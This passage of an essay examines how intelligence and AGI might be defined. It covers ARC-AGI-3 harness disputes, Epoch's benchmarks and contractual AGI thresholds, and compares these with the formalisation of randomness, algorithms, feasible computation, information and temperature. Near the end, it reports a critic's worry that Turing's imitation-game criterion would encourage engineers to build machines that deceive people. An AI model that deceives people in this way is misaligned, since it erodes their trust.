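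A perfect score is also harder to get than it sounds. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline for each level is based only on people who completed it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Defining general intelligence as a score of 100% would therefore probably exclude most of the people the foundation recruited.

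### The same model with a different memory

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Bigio and Sanders found that this harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3%.

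The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for both kinds of setup. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with an adapted harness that preserved its reasoning. With the adapted harness, it still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so the harness mattered more than the amount of thinking in this case.

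The harness can also change the ranking. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. But ARC Prize lists Fable at 97.72% and Astra at 100%. Fable's listed score is so far above its standard one that it must come from a different setup. The choice of reference machine creates a similar problem for universal intelligence, but this reversal involved two leading models and setups that nobody had rigged.

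ARC Prize says that the standard setup compares models using the same minimal interface, while the adapted setup measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapted score seems to be better evidence about the systems people use, since we wouldn't test a person by erasing their thoughts after every move. But a harness can also contain someone else's solution. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 that raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1% and left it at 0% on another. The official leaderboard therefore excludes harnesses designed for these games. The foundation has to decide where general-purpose memory ends and outside help begins, since its definition of intelligence doesn't specify this.

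### Correcting the measure or moving the target?

When systems master one ARC test, the foundation releases a harder one. A critic could say the foundation is changing the meaning of intelligence to keep machines from qualifying. The designers answer that they are measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, which is "definitionally a moving target" because it shrinks as AI improves. They define AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

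Part of each change does correct the measure. The designers believe that developers trained models on huge numbers of tasks similar to those in the first two versions, whether or not they meant to target the tests. Their evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's number code for colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. If a model has practised on millions of similar tasks, its score is weaker evidence of how well it learns something unfamiliar. Replacing the tasks then brings the test closer to measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it.

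The move from grids to games adds new demands, exploring and finding a goal. A system could be excellent at inferring rules from examples but poor at deciding what to try next. One could argue that these skills were always part of learning efficiently, and Chollet's definition is broad enough to allow this, but it doesn't specify how much they should count.

The foundation also chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. This is a sensible way to find out what AI still can't do, but it makes the test a poor basis for a definition, because which tasks qualify depends on which machines exist. If engineers had solved the games before the grids, the series might have appeared in the opposite order.

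The designers don't think a perfect score settles whether a model is AGI. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result a step change but said it was not claiming the model was AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. It is considering future tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Such tests would be hard to fit into a series whose tasks ordinary people find easy.

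### Equal totals and unequal work

A broader set of tasks may not solve this, because the ranking of systems can depend on which tasks are counted. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, the order reverses, with 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable.

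Epoch also tested models on work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In the first round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, both averaging 65% against the standard Epoch expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how well models do real work. Benchmark designers often calibrate tests to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

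*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, but that Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

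One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and a different sample gives a different ranking of models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design and finance. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and they criticise benchmarks whose fields are chosen by share of the economy. Their choice of fields is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but someone interested in the whole economy has good reason to choose differently.

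People also disagree about which failures count as failures of intelligence. Mowshowitz describes Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Someone who thinks understanding other people is part of intelligence would call the same behaviour a gap in its intelligence. We can record the behaviour with a longer list of tasks, but we can't use that list to determine which of them is using the word "intelligence" correctly.

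### Where to draw the line for general AI

Companies and researchers often want a threshold instead of a score, to decide whether a system counts as AGI. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels that rate performance and breadth separately. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult. The next two levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the top level requires outperforming everyone. A system can be superhuman at one narrow task without being general, as the protein-folding program AlphaFold was. To reach a general level, it has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks.

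Morris and colleagues proposed a scheme of levels that handles differences of degree well and makes clear that "as good as a human" is ambiguous until someone says which human. But they left the list of tasks open and expected it to grow, so two people could apply the scheme carefully and still place the same system at different levels.

OpenAI's charter has a more practical threshold, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This threshold shifts as prices and technology change which work is valuable. It also isn't clear whether to count jobs, hours or wages. If machines took over all of an economy's office work but none of its plumbing, nursing or building, they might pass by one count and fail by another. The same machines would meet the description of AGI given by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a system that can do almost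 any *cognitive* task people can do.

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft gave legal consequences to the question of whether AGI had been achieved. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but they depend on competitors and customers as well as the system. Under terms announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A panel can settle a dispute between two companies, but they need one because the definition of AGI doesn't decide the case, whereas no one needs a panel to say what "computable" means.

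GPT-6.2 Astra shows how far these thresholds can diverge. The foundation says a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency on games it hasn't seen. Astra passes with the adapted harness and fails with the standard one. It also fails Epoch's standard for employees. That is evidence that it fails the threshold in OpenAI's charter too, but not proof, because Epoch's tasks are a tiny part of the economy.

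Even a single result can lead to opposite verdicts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era because GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a test. The organisation that designed the test declined to call the model AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with it. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the result impressive but expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

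### Replacing generality with adaptability

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for giving up AGI as a goal. They argue that human intelligence isn't general, because people are good mainly at what their ancestors needed to survive. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he seems good at chess because we compare him with other people, and ordinary computers play far better.

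Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, since it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with realistic limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even with unlimited time and data, the brain couldn't learn everything computable if it is itself computable, because Legg proved that every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence.

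Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They want to measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, since an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably do each worse than a specialised system would.

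This avoids requiring one system to be good at everything, and like Chollet, it ranks a novice that learns quickly above an expert that no longer learns. But the definition and the measure can give different results. One system might reach 80% of human skill in an hour and never improve, while another takes a year and then beats everyone. The first learns faster at the start, but only the second meets the definition. Goldfeder and colleagues also let readers decide what makes a task useful, whether economic value, social agreement or something else. Each choice gives a different set of tasks, so the problem of weights returns.

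They reject universal intelligence, one of the rival definitions, as "not feasible" because no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. This is a good reason not to make it an engineering goal, but a weak objection to it as a definition. Turing's definition of computability works well even though nobody can build a Turing machine with an unlimited tape.

### Starting with crude instruments

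Defenders of benchmarks can reply that science usually begins with imperfect measurements. People had rough thermometers before they had a good theory of temperature, and they improved both together. On this view, the need to replace the ARC tests is not a failing, and demanding a finished definition first would prevent researchers from learning what a better definition should include.

Past results give this some support. For years, language models scored higher on most benchmarks as developers made them larger, but they still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores on that test rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that no other benchmark at the time identified this change precisely. The designers are judging their own test, but it did separate these reasoning models from earlier ones more clearly than other benchmarks had.

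ARC-AGI-3 also produced a result its designers did not expect, as a useful benchmark sometimes should. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, whereas the designers had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. The dispute over harnesses was also useful because it showed that the standard scores partly measured how well a model performs without its usual memory, and the foundation changed what it reports.

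Developers can read about a benchmark and train for it, whereas a liquid doesn't respond to the published design of a thermometer. A benchmark can therefore become a worse measure after its release. It can also stop being useful quickly. AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months. That leaves little time to learn from one version before designing the next.

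The versions of ARC-AGI also don't form a common scale. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 96.5%, and similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, 81.7% and 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. Different harnesses may explain some of that gap, but no rule converts a score on one version into a score on another.

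The results have also done little to sharpen the concept. Chollet's idea of efficient learning is broadly the same as it was in 2019, though the tasks and scoring have changed. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common. This helps to separate strong models from weak ones, but it helps much less with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose order depends on the harness and the choice of work. Researchers would have to agree on what all the tests are meant to measure before they could call one of those rankings an error.

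## How did attempts to formalise other everyday concepts turn out?

Computability may have been an unusually lucky case. Mathematicians and scientists have also tried to define randomness, algorithms, feasible computation, information and temperature exactly. Some of these attempts ended in agreement and others didn't, so comparing them gives a better idea of what agreement requires than looking at computability alone.

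### Randomness

Legg and Hutter took randomness as their model of how to define a concept. People call a sequence random when it has no pattern, and ordinary probability theory doesn't capture this. *From von Mises’ Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales* (Zaffora Blando, 2015) compares two records of fifty coin tosses, one irregular and the other alternating between 0 and 1. A fair coin produces each with the same probability, 2^(−50), but hardly anyone would call the alternating one random.

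In 1919 the Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence is random if no gambling system works against it. Abraham Wald and Church later made this precise. In their version, the share of 1s must settle at one half, both in the whole sequence and in any endless selection from it by a computable rule that decides whether to take each bit before seeing it. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, this definition seemed satisfactory until 1939, when Jean Ville found sequences that meet it but lack properties everyone expects of random ones. In one such sequence, the 1s are never in the minority, however many bits one counts, whereas with a real coin each side falls behind again and again. Ville's sequence refuted the definition much as Ackermann's function had refuted the idea that every computable function is primitive recursive.

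In 1966 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf tried to cover all such requirements at once. No sequence can pass every conceivable test, because for each sequence there is a test that rejects only that sequence. He therefore allowed only tests that a program can describe. Each test consists of smaller and smaller sets of sequences, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. For each set, the program lists the finite beginnings that put a sequence in it, and repeated flips of a fair coin produce a member of Uₙ with probability at most 2^(−n). A sequence fails the test if it belongs to all the sets, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test.

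For example, let Uₙ contain every sequence in which the two bits in each of the first n pairs match, as in 11 00 00 11. Each pair matches with probability 1/2, so Uₙ has probability 2^(−n). A sequence made entirely of matching pairs belongs to every Uₙ and so fails the test. A fair coin has probability 0 of producing a sequence that fails a given test. Each test needs a program, so the tests can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and therefore with probability 1 a fair coin tossed forever produces a sequence that passes them all.

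Another approach is to call a sequence random if no program can compress it. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that this gives the same class of sequences. Franklin and Porter (2020) explain in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is a constant c such that, for every n, its first n bits have a Kolmogorov complexity of at least n − c. Part of the reason is that compressible sequences are rare. The probability that coin flips produce a sequence with an initial segment that can be shortened by more than c bits is at most 2^(−c), so compressibility is itself a test. Conversely, if a sequence fails a test, a program can use the pattern to compress it, as in the sequence of matching pairs, where every second bit is redundant.

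The theorem holds when complexity is measured on a machine where no program is the beginning of another, which is the kind Legg and Hutter use. Martin-Löf had shown that with the simplest version of complexity, every infinite sequence has beginnings that can be shortened by more than any fixed c, so nothing would count as random. By the invariance theorem, switching between machines of the required kind changes each complexity by at most a constant, and a larger c allows for that. Randomness therefore doesn't depend on the reference machine, although universal intelligence, which uses the same notion of complexity, does depend on it.

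Schnorr also proved an equivalence with betting, in which a gambler bets on each bit of a sequence at even odds and can't borrow. The sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no strategy from a certain class makes the gambler's capital grow without limit. But Schnorr thought this class was too large, because it includes strategies for which a program can produce better and better lower estimates of the gambler's capital without ever knowing how close they are. He asked why estimates from below should be enough. He also objected that the winnings might grow too slowly for anyone to notice.

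If we allow only strategies whose capital a program can compute, we get computable randomness. If we also require the winnings to grow at a noticeable rate, we get Schnorr randomness. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse holds. Kurtz randomness is weaker still, and Franklin and Porter think one could reasonably deny that it is a proper notion of randomness.

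Other critics think Martin-Löf's definition counts too many sequences as random. Gregory Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal machine stops when it runs a program chosen by coin tosses. Its binary digits are Martin-Löf random, but a program can approach Ω from below by running more and more programs and adding 2^(−L) whenever one of length L stops. Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein argued that truly random sequences shouldn't have this much structure and favoured a stricter definition that excludes Ω.

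The claim that Martin-Löf's definition captures the intuitive notion of randomness is called the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis. *Randomness* (2015) says that researchers on the foundations of randomness consider the problem of formalising it solved. Zaffora Blando disagrees, pointing out that Schnorr randomness and several other rivals also have equivalent definitions in terms of tests, betting and compression, so equivalence results don't single out Martin-Löf's. Of six properties she considers that mathematicians want a definition to have, Martin-Löf randomness has all and Schnorr randomness has nearly all. She concludes that several definitions are legitimate.

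Zaffora Blando's evidence seems to favour Martin-Löf randomness a little more than that. Some computable procedures turn one sequence of fair coin tosses into another. We might want them always to turn random sequences into random ones, and want every random output to come from at least one random input. She notes that Martin-Löf randomness is the weakest of the algorithmic definitions to meet both conditions. That is a good reason to prefer it, but only for someone who cares about both.

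Christopher Porter (2016), in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness*, rejects the theses altogether. He argues that we should judge a definition of randomness by whether it captures what is typical in the sense of theorems that hold "almost everywhere", rather than by whether it captures an intuitive conception. For example, a function that never decreases has a definite slope at almost every point. The points between 0 and 1 where every computable function of this kind has a slope are exactly those with computably random binary digits. For computable functions that may also fall, but whose total rise and fall is finite, they are the Martin-Löf random points, so the appropriate definition depends on the theorem.

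This dispute is much narrower than the one over intelligence. A fair coin tossed forever produces, with probability 1, a sequence that is random by all these definitions, so the definitions give different results only for sequences that, taken together, have probability 0. Definitions of intelligence, by contrast, give different results for people, chess programs and language models.

### Algorithms

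Turing's definition settles which functions have an algorithm, but not what an algorithm is. Gurevich used three axioms to define algorithms that work in separate steps and do a limited amount of work in each. These were the first three of the axioms that he and Dershowitz later applied to the Church–Turing thesis. He proved that every such algorithm has an "abstract state machine" that matches it step for step. Unlike a Turing machine, an abstract state machine can treat an operation such as division as a single step.

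In *What is an algorithm?* (2000), the logician Yiannis Moschovakis argues that no machine can faithfully model mergesort, which sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half in the same way and merging the results. One difficulty is that this description doesn't fix which half to sort first, while an ordinary machine has to pick one. He thinks a system of equations in which a function can refer to itself describes an algorithm better than a machine does. Blass and Gurevich, in *Algorithms vs. Machines*, replied that several abstract state machines working together can describe mergesort at its natural level of detail.

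That reply didn't end the dispute. *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms* (2020) considers Gurevich's account convincing for step-by-step algorithms, but notes that there was no comparable theory of recursive or distributed algorithms at the time of the debate. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, Gurevich and Moschovakis gave very different answers at the same symposium, even about classical step-by-step algorithms.

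Another problem is deciding when two programs express the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore asked for an exact criterion, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that none exists. For example, people usually describe Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor using division, but Euclid used repeated subtraction. Starting from 48 and 18, this gives 30 and 18, 12 and 18, 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, yet the subtraction version is slower, and a child who hasn't learned division can use it.

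Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on why someone is asking. Suppose one program uses another's output. It can store the whole output, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recompute each character as needed, which is slow but takes little memory. A programmer short of memory will count these as two algorithms, while someone with plenty of memory and time may consider the difference an implementation detail.

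Even one person with one purpose may judge A to be the same algorithm as B, and B the same as C, but not A the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and then merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort, a different algorithm, if a single stack holds them all. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but if every such change leaves the algorithm the same, then mergesort and insertion sort must be the same algorithm.

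Recent proposals avoid this problem by changing the question. A 2025 paper that reuses the title *When are two algorithms the same?* replaces sameness with a distance between programs, so many small steps can add up to a large distance. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows stand for operations on data, and specifies when a program implements one. Every program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the division version, since repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse is false because there are other ways to find one. Seiller therefore uses an ordering instead of the equivalence Shore wanted. The distance and the ordering may be more useful than that equivalence, but they don't provide it.

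Computer scientists have managed well without a general definition of an algorithm. They can prove how many comparisons mergesort needs without saying what all algorithms have in common, so they have had little pressure to agree on one.

### Feasible computation

An effective method can still be useless in practice. A truth table for a formula with 100 letters has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which would take about 40 trillion years to fill in at a billion rows per second. In the 1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed counting a problem as feasible if some method solves it in polynomial time. The number of steps such a method takes on an input of length n never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

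The definition doesn't depend on which ordinary kind of computer is used, because these machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. If a method takes n³ steps on one machine and another machine needs the square of that, it takes n⁶ steps there, which is still polynomial. A stricter standard, such as one requiring roughly n steps, would depend on the machine. For example, a machine with two tapes can check whether a string reads the same backwards in roughly n steps, but a machine with one tape needs roughly n². Quantum computers might be an exception, since many researchers suspect that they can factor large numbers in polynomial time and that ordinary computers can't.

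Polynomial time only roughly matches the everyday idea of feasibility. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible, though it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length 10. One that takes 2^(n/1000) steps counts as infeasible, though it handles an input of length 10,000 in about a thousand steps. Some mismatches are unavoidable, because mathematicians have proved that some problems can be solved in about n¹⁰¹ steps but not in n¹⁰⁰.

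Computer scientists know all this and use the definition anyway. Most of the polynomial-time methods they discover have small exponents. The definition also supports a large body of theory, including the question of whether P equals NP, which is equivalent to asking whether any polynomial-time method can recognise tautologies. Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook defined the polynomial-time functions without mentioning time, by restricting how functions can be built through recursion. Their result makes the class look natural, but a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is still impractical.

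### Information

In everyday speech, information is about something. Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Labs, left this out in 1948, writing that the meaning of messages was "irrelevant to the engineering problem". He measured only how unpredictable they are. If a source sends symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy, in bits per symbol, is

**H = −Σ p × log₂ p**

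Suppose a source sends A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per symbol. If we write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, messages also average 1.75 bits per symbol, compared with 2 if every symbol gets two bits. Shannon proved that no code can do better on average without losing some of the message. He also proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that people can send information at any rate below it with as few errors as they like.

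He also derived the formula from a list of conditions that a measure of uncertainty should meet. One was that splitting a choice into two successive choices shouldn't change the total uncertainty. Apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets all his conditions. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi weakened the condition about splitting choices and found a family of other measures. The conditions alone might therefore have left room for dispute, but the theorems about codes and channels gave engineers a reason to use Shannon's measure.

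Shannon's measure of information leaves out meaning, and no theory of meaningful information has won anything like the same acceptance. A page of random letters has more information in Shannon's sense than a page of a novel, because it is harder to predict. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Carnap tried to define the information in a sentence's meaning by how many possibilities the sentence rules out. A contradiction rules out every possibility, so on their account it has the most information.

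### Temperature

People could tell hot from cold long before they could measure temperature, but touch is a poor guide. Metal feels colder than wood in the same room because it draws heat from the hand faster. Early thermometers weren't comparable with one another. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that instrument makers had their own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another", as quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on Hasok Chang's history of the subject.

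Thermometer makers solved part of this problem with fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water. These points still needed care, because water in a very smooth vessel can heat past its usual boiling point without boiling. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes a further problem. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer may agree at both fixed points, but when one reads 50 degrees the other may not. To tell which liquid expands evenly, we would already need to know the true temperature.

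In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. This gave scientists a reason to stop relying on mercury at those temperatures, though it didn't prove that air thermometers were correct.

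Early theories disagreed about how temperature relates to molecular speed. According to NYU, John Herapath proposed in 1820 that temperature is proportional to the speed of a body's molecules, while John Waterston proposed in 1843 that it is proportional to the square of the speed. Doubling the speed would double the temperature on Herapath's theory and quadruple it on Waterston's.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a concept of temperature that didn't depend on any particular thermometer. He based it on an ideal heat engine, whose efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. In the version he adopted in 1854, if the engine takes 400 joules of heat from a hot body and passes 300 to a cold one, the two temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever the engine is made of. His 1848 version was also independent of any particular substance but spaced the degrees differently,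 so that requirement alone didn't determine the scale. The later version had the advantage of agreeing closely with air thermometers. It also fitted the theory of gases, in which Waterston's proposal that temperature is proportional to the square of the molecules' speed turned out to be correct.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains, researchers begin from an imperfect position and use what they find to correct it. Defenders of AI benchmarks hope for something similar, but benchmarks lack an advantage that thermometers had. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers normally rank baths in the same order of hotness, even though they give different readings for how much hotter one is than another. Water is an exception because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, so a water thermometer would rank a bath at 1 °C above one at 4 °C. Scientists could reject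 water because other thermometers consistently gave the opposite order, and because heat flows from the warmer bath to the cooler one when they touch.

### What went with agreement

Four features that computability had also appear in most of the successful cases:

| Concept | Narrowed target | Independent of notation or instrument | Theorems or laws that need it | Separate routes to the same result | Agreement today |
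|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Infinite sequences, not physical chance | Yes | Yes | Yes, but rivals have them too | A leading definition with serious rivals |
| Algorithm | Only for some types | No | Few | No | None in general |
| Feasible computation | Growth in running time | Yes, for ordinary computers | Yes | Yes, to the class of functions | Accepted as an idealisation |
| Information | Unpredictability, not meaning | Yes, apart from the unit | Yes | Yes | Strong for communication, none for meaning |
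| Temperature | Separate from how hot things feel | Only since Kelvin | Yes | Yes | Nearly universal |

The concept of an algorithm fits the pattern best, since it mostly lacks all four features and has no agreed general definition. Randomness fits less well, because Martin-Löf's definition has all four features but so do some of its rivals. This suggests that the features can make a definition respectable without making it the only one. The definition of feasible computation matches ordinary usage poorly, but researchers accepted it anyway. Temperature had no definition independent of instruments for well over a century, so a concept that lacks a feature may still gain it later.

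Narrowing a concept seems to help only if people agree on what to leave out. Engineers willingly left out meaning because they wanted to send messages whatever the messages meant. Intelligence researchers have also narrowed their concept, but they leave out different things. Legg and Hutter ignore the resources an agent uses, Choi ignores how a system came to know something, and Chollet discounts skill that comes from built-in knowledge or extra training.

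Five cases can't establish that these features cause agreement. Agreement may sometimes cause the features instead, since mathematicians are more likely to look for equivalent versions of a definition they already like. It is also easy to call a target well narrowed once its definition has succeeded. All five concepts come from mathematics, computer science and physics. A fairer sample would include concepts closer to psychology, such as health or personality, chosen by someone who didn't know how attempts to define them had turned out.

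## Is intelligence the wrong kind of concept for one formal definition?

Turing seems to have thought that intelligence was a different kind of concept from computability. In a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he wrote that the idea of intelligence is "emotional rather than mathematical". If he was right, a better formula may not help settle the definition. Others have argued that intelligence can't have a single formal definition because people use the word as praise, because it covers many unrelated abilities, or because minds are too messy for a simple theory.

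### Does intelligence depend on the observer?

In the last part of his report, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing says that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He says we are little tempted to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if its behaviour seems to have little plan. So a machine might seem intelligent to a stranger but not to the engineer who built it. Computability is different, because a function remains computable however well someone understands it.

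Turing had tried a small experiment in which someone played chess against a person and against a "paper machine", another person following written rules by hand. The player could find it hard to tell which was which. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) extended the idea to conversation. In its imitation game, an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden computer and has to work out which is the computer.

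Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, notes that people routinely understand Turing's test as behaviourist, meaning that it judges intelligence by behaviour alone. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2022) rejects that reading in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*. She argues that Turing saw intelligence as response-dependent, as several philosophers think colour is. On a simple version of that view, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. In her version of Turing's criterion, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game that allows any topic. "Average" excludes experts on machines, and "in the actual world" excludes enormous lookup tables that nobody could build.

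Her best evidence is the design of the game. Turing asks how often the interrogator will be wrong, which is a poor way to test a machine's behaviour because the interrogator might be gullible. Giving the computer a set of tasks would be simpler. The design makes more sense if the interrogator's reaction is part of what Turing meant by intelligence.

The philosopher Peter Millican thinks Turing was only warning us against prejudice when we judge machines. Proudfoot replies that Turing used "emotional" in several ways. He dismissed some objections to machine intelligence as "purely emotional", but he never mentions bias in the section on emotional concepts. Turing wrote so little about this that neither reading is certain, though Proudfoot's explains more of the game.

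Bernardo Gonçalves objects to the response-dependent idea itself. He calls an emotional concept a "mathematically empty notion" that couldn't help anyone build an intelligent machine, and he thinks it would encourage engineers to build machines that deceive people. Proudfoot answers that researchers need a way to recognize success, even if it doesn't tell them how to achieve it. She adds that the game limits bias because the interrogator can't see the machine, and anyone inclined to treat machines as people should be equally generous to both players.

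Shlomo Danziger has a more radical interpretation, in which a machine is intelligent if society comes to see it as intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with Turing's remark that it would be absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll.

Even if intelligence depends on observers, it could still have an exact definition. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination used measurements of seventeen people to define a "standard observer" for colour. Anyone can use its tables to calculate whether two lights would match for that observer. Researchers could similarly define a standard interrogator.

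People's reactions to machines change much faster than their colour vision. Turing remarked that when a machine masters something, people say they "wouldn't call it thinking". A standard interrogator would therefore have to be defined for a particular year, and a machine might pass with one year's interrogator and fail with another's. Turing also accepted that an intelligent machine might fail the game, so his criterion is only a sufficient condition, and a full definition would have to cover intelligent machines that fail.

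### A term of praise that rivals compete for

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as democracy, are "essentially contested". People who use these concepts competently keep disagreeing about when they apply, because applying them also expresses approval. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, argues that AGI has several of the features Gallie described. Calling a system AGI expresses approval, the concept has many parts, and new cases can change how people use it. Rival groups also know that others dispute its meaning, and they take advantage of this.

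The paper points out that whoever defines AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, which can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. It considers, for example, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim succeeded only under performance-based definitions. It failed under definitions based on human psychology or efficient learning, and economic definitions couldn't settle it without data on how much human labour the systems had replaced. The paper's one author chose and scored the definitions, but the split is what one would expect from the definitions' wording.

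*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says AGI only partly fits Gallie's account. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example of what they are arguing about, and the paper leaves open whether AGI has one. Humans are an obvious candidate, though researchers disagree about which human features matter. The paper still predicts that more evidence about what machines can do won't end the dispute.

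But a term of praise can acquire a neutral technical meaning. "Fit" is usually a compliment, but biologists use "fitness" for roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave. By that standard, a sickly animal with many young can be fitter than a strong one with none. "Efficient" is also a compliment, but an engine's efficiency is the share of its heat that it turns into work, which is the same whether or not engineers like the engine.

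The formal definition of "rational" has been less successful. In decision theory, people are rational if their preferences are consistent in certain ways, whatever those preferences are. Someone who consistently prefers more pain to less would qualify, but many people refuse to call such a person rational. The technical meaning therefore hasn't replaced the ordinary one.

Biologists and engineers had uses for the neutral concept, and nobody's income depended on which animal counted as fit. AGI is different because companies have written it into contracts. But commercial interests can't explain the whole disagreement about intelligence. Wang and Hutter disagree about whether AIXI is intelligent, even though no contract depends on the answer.

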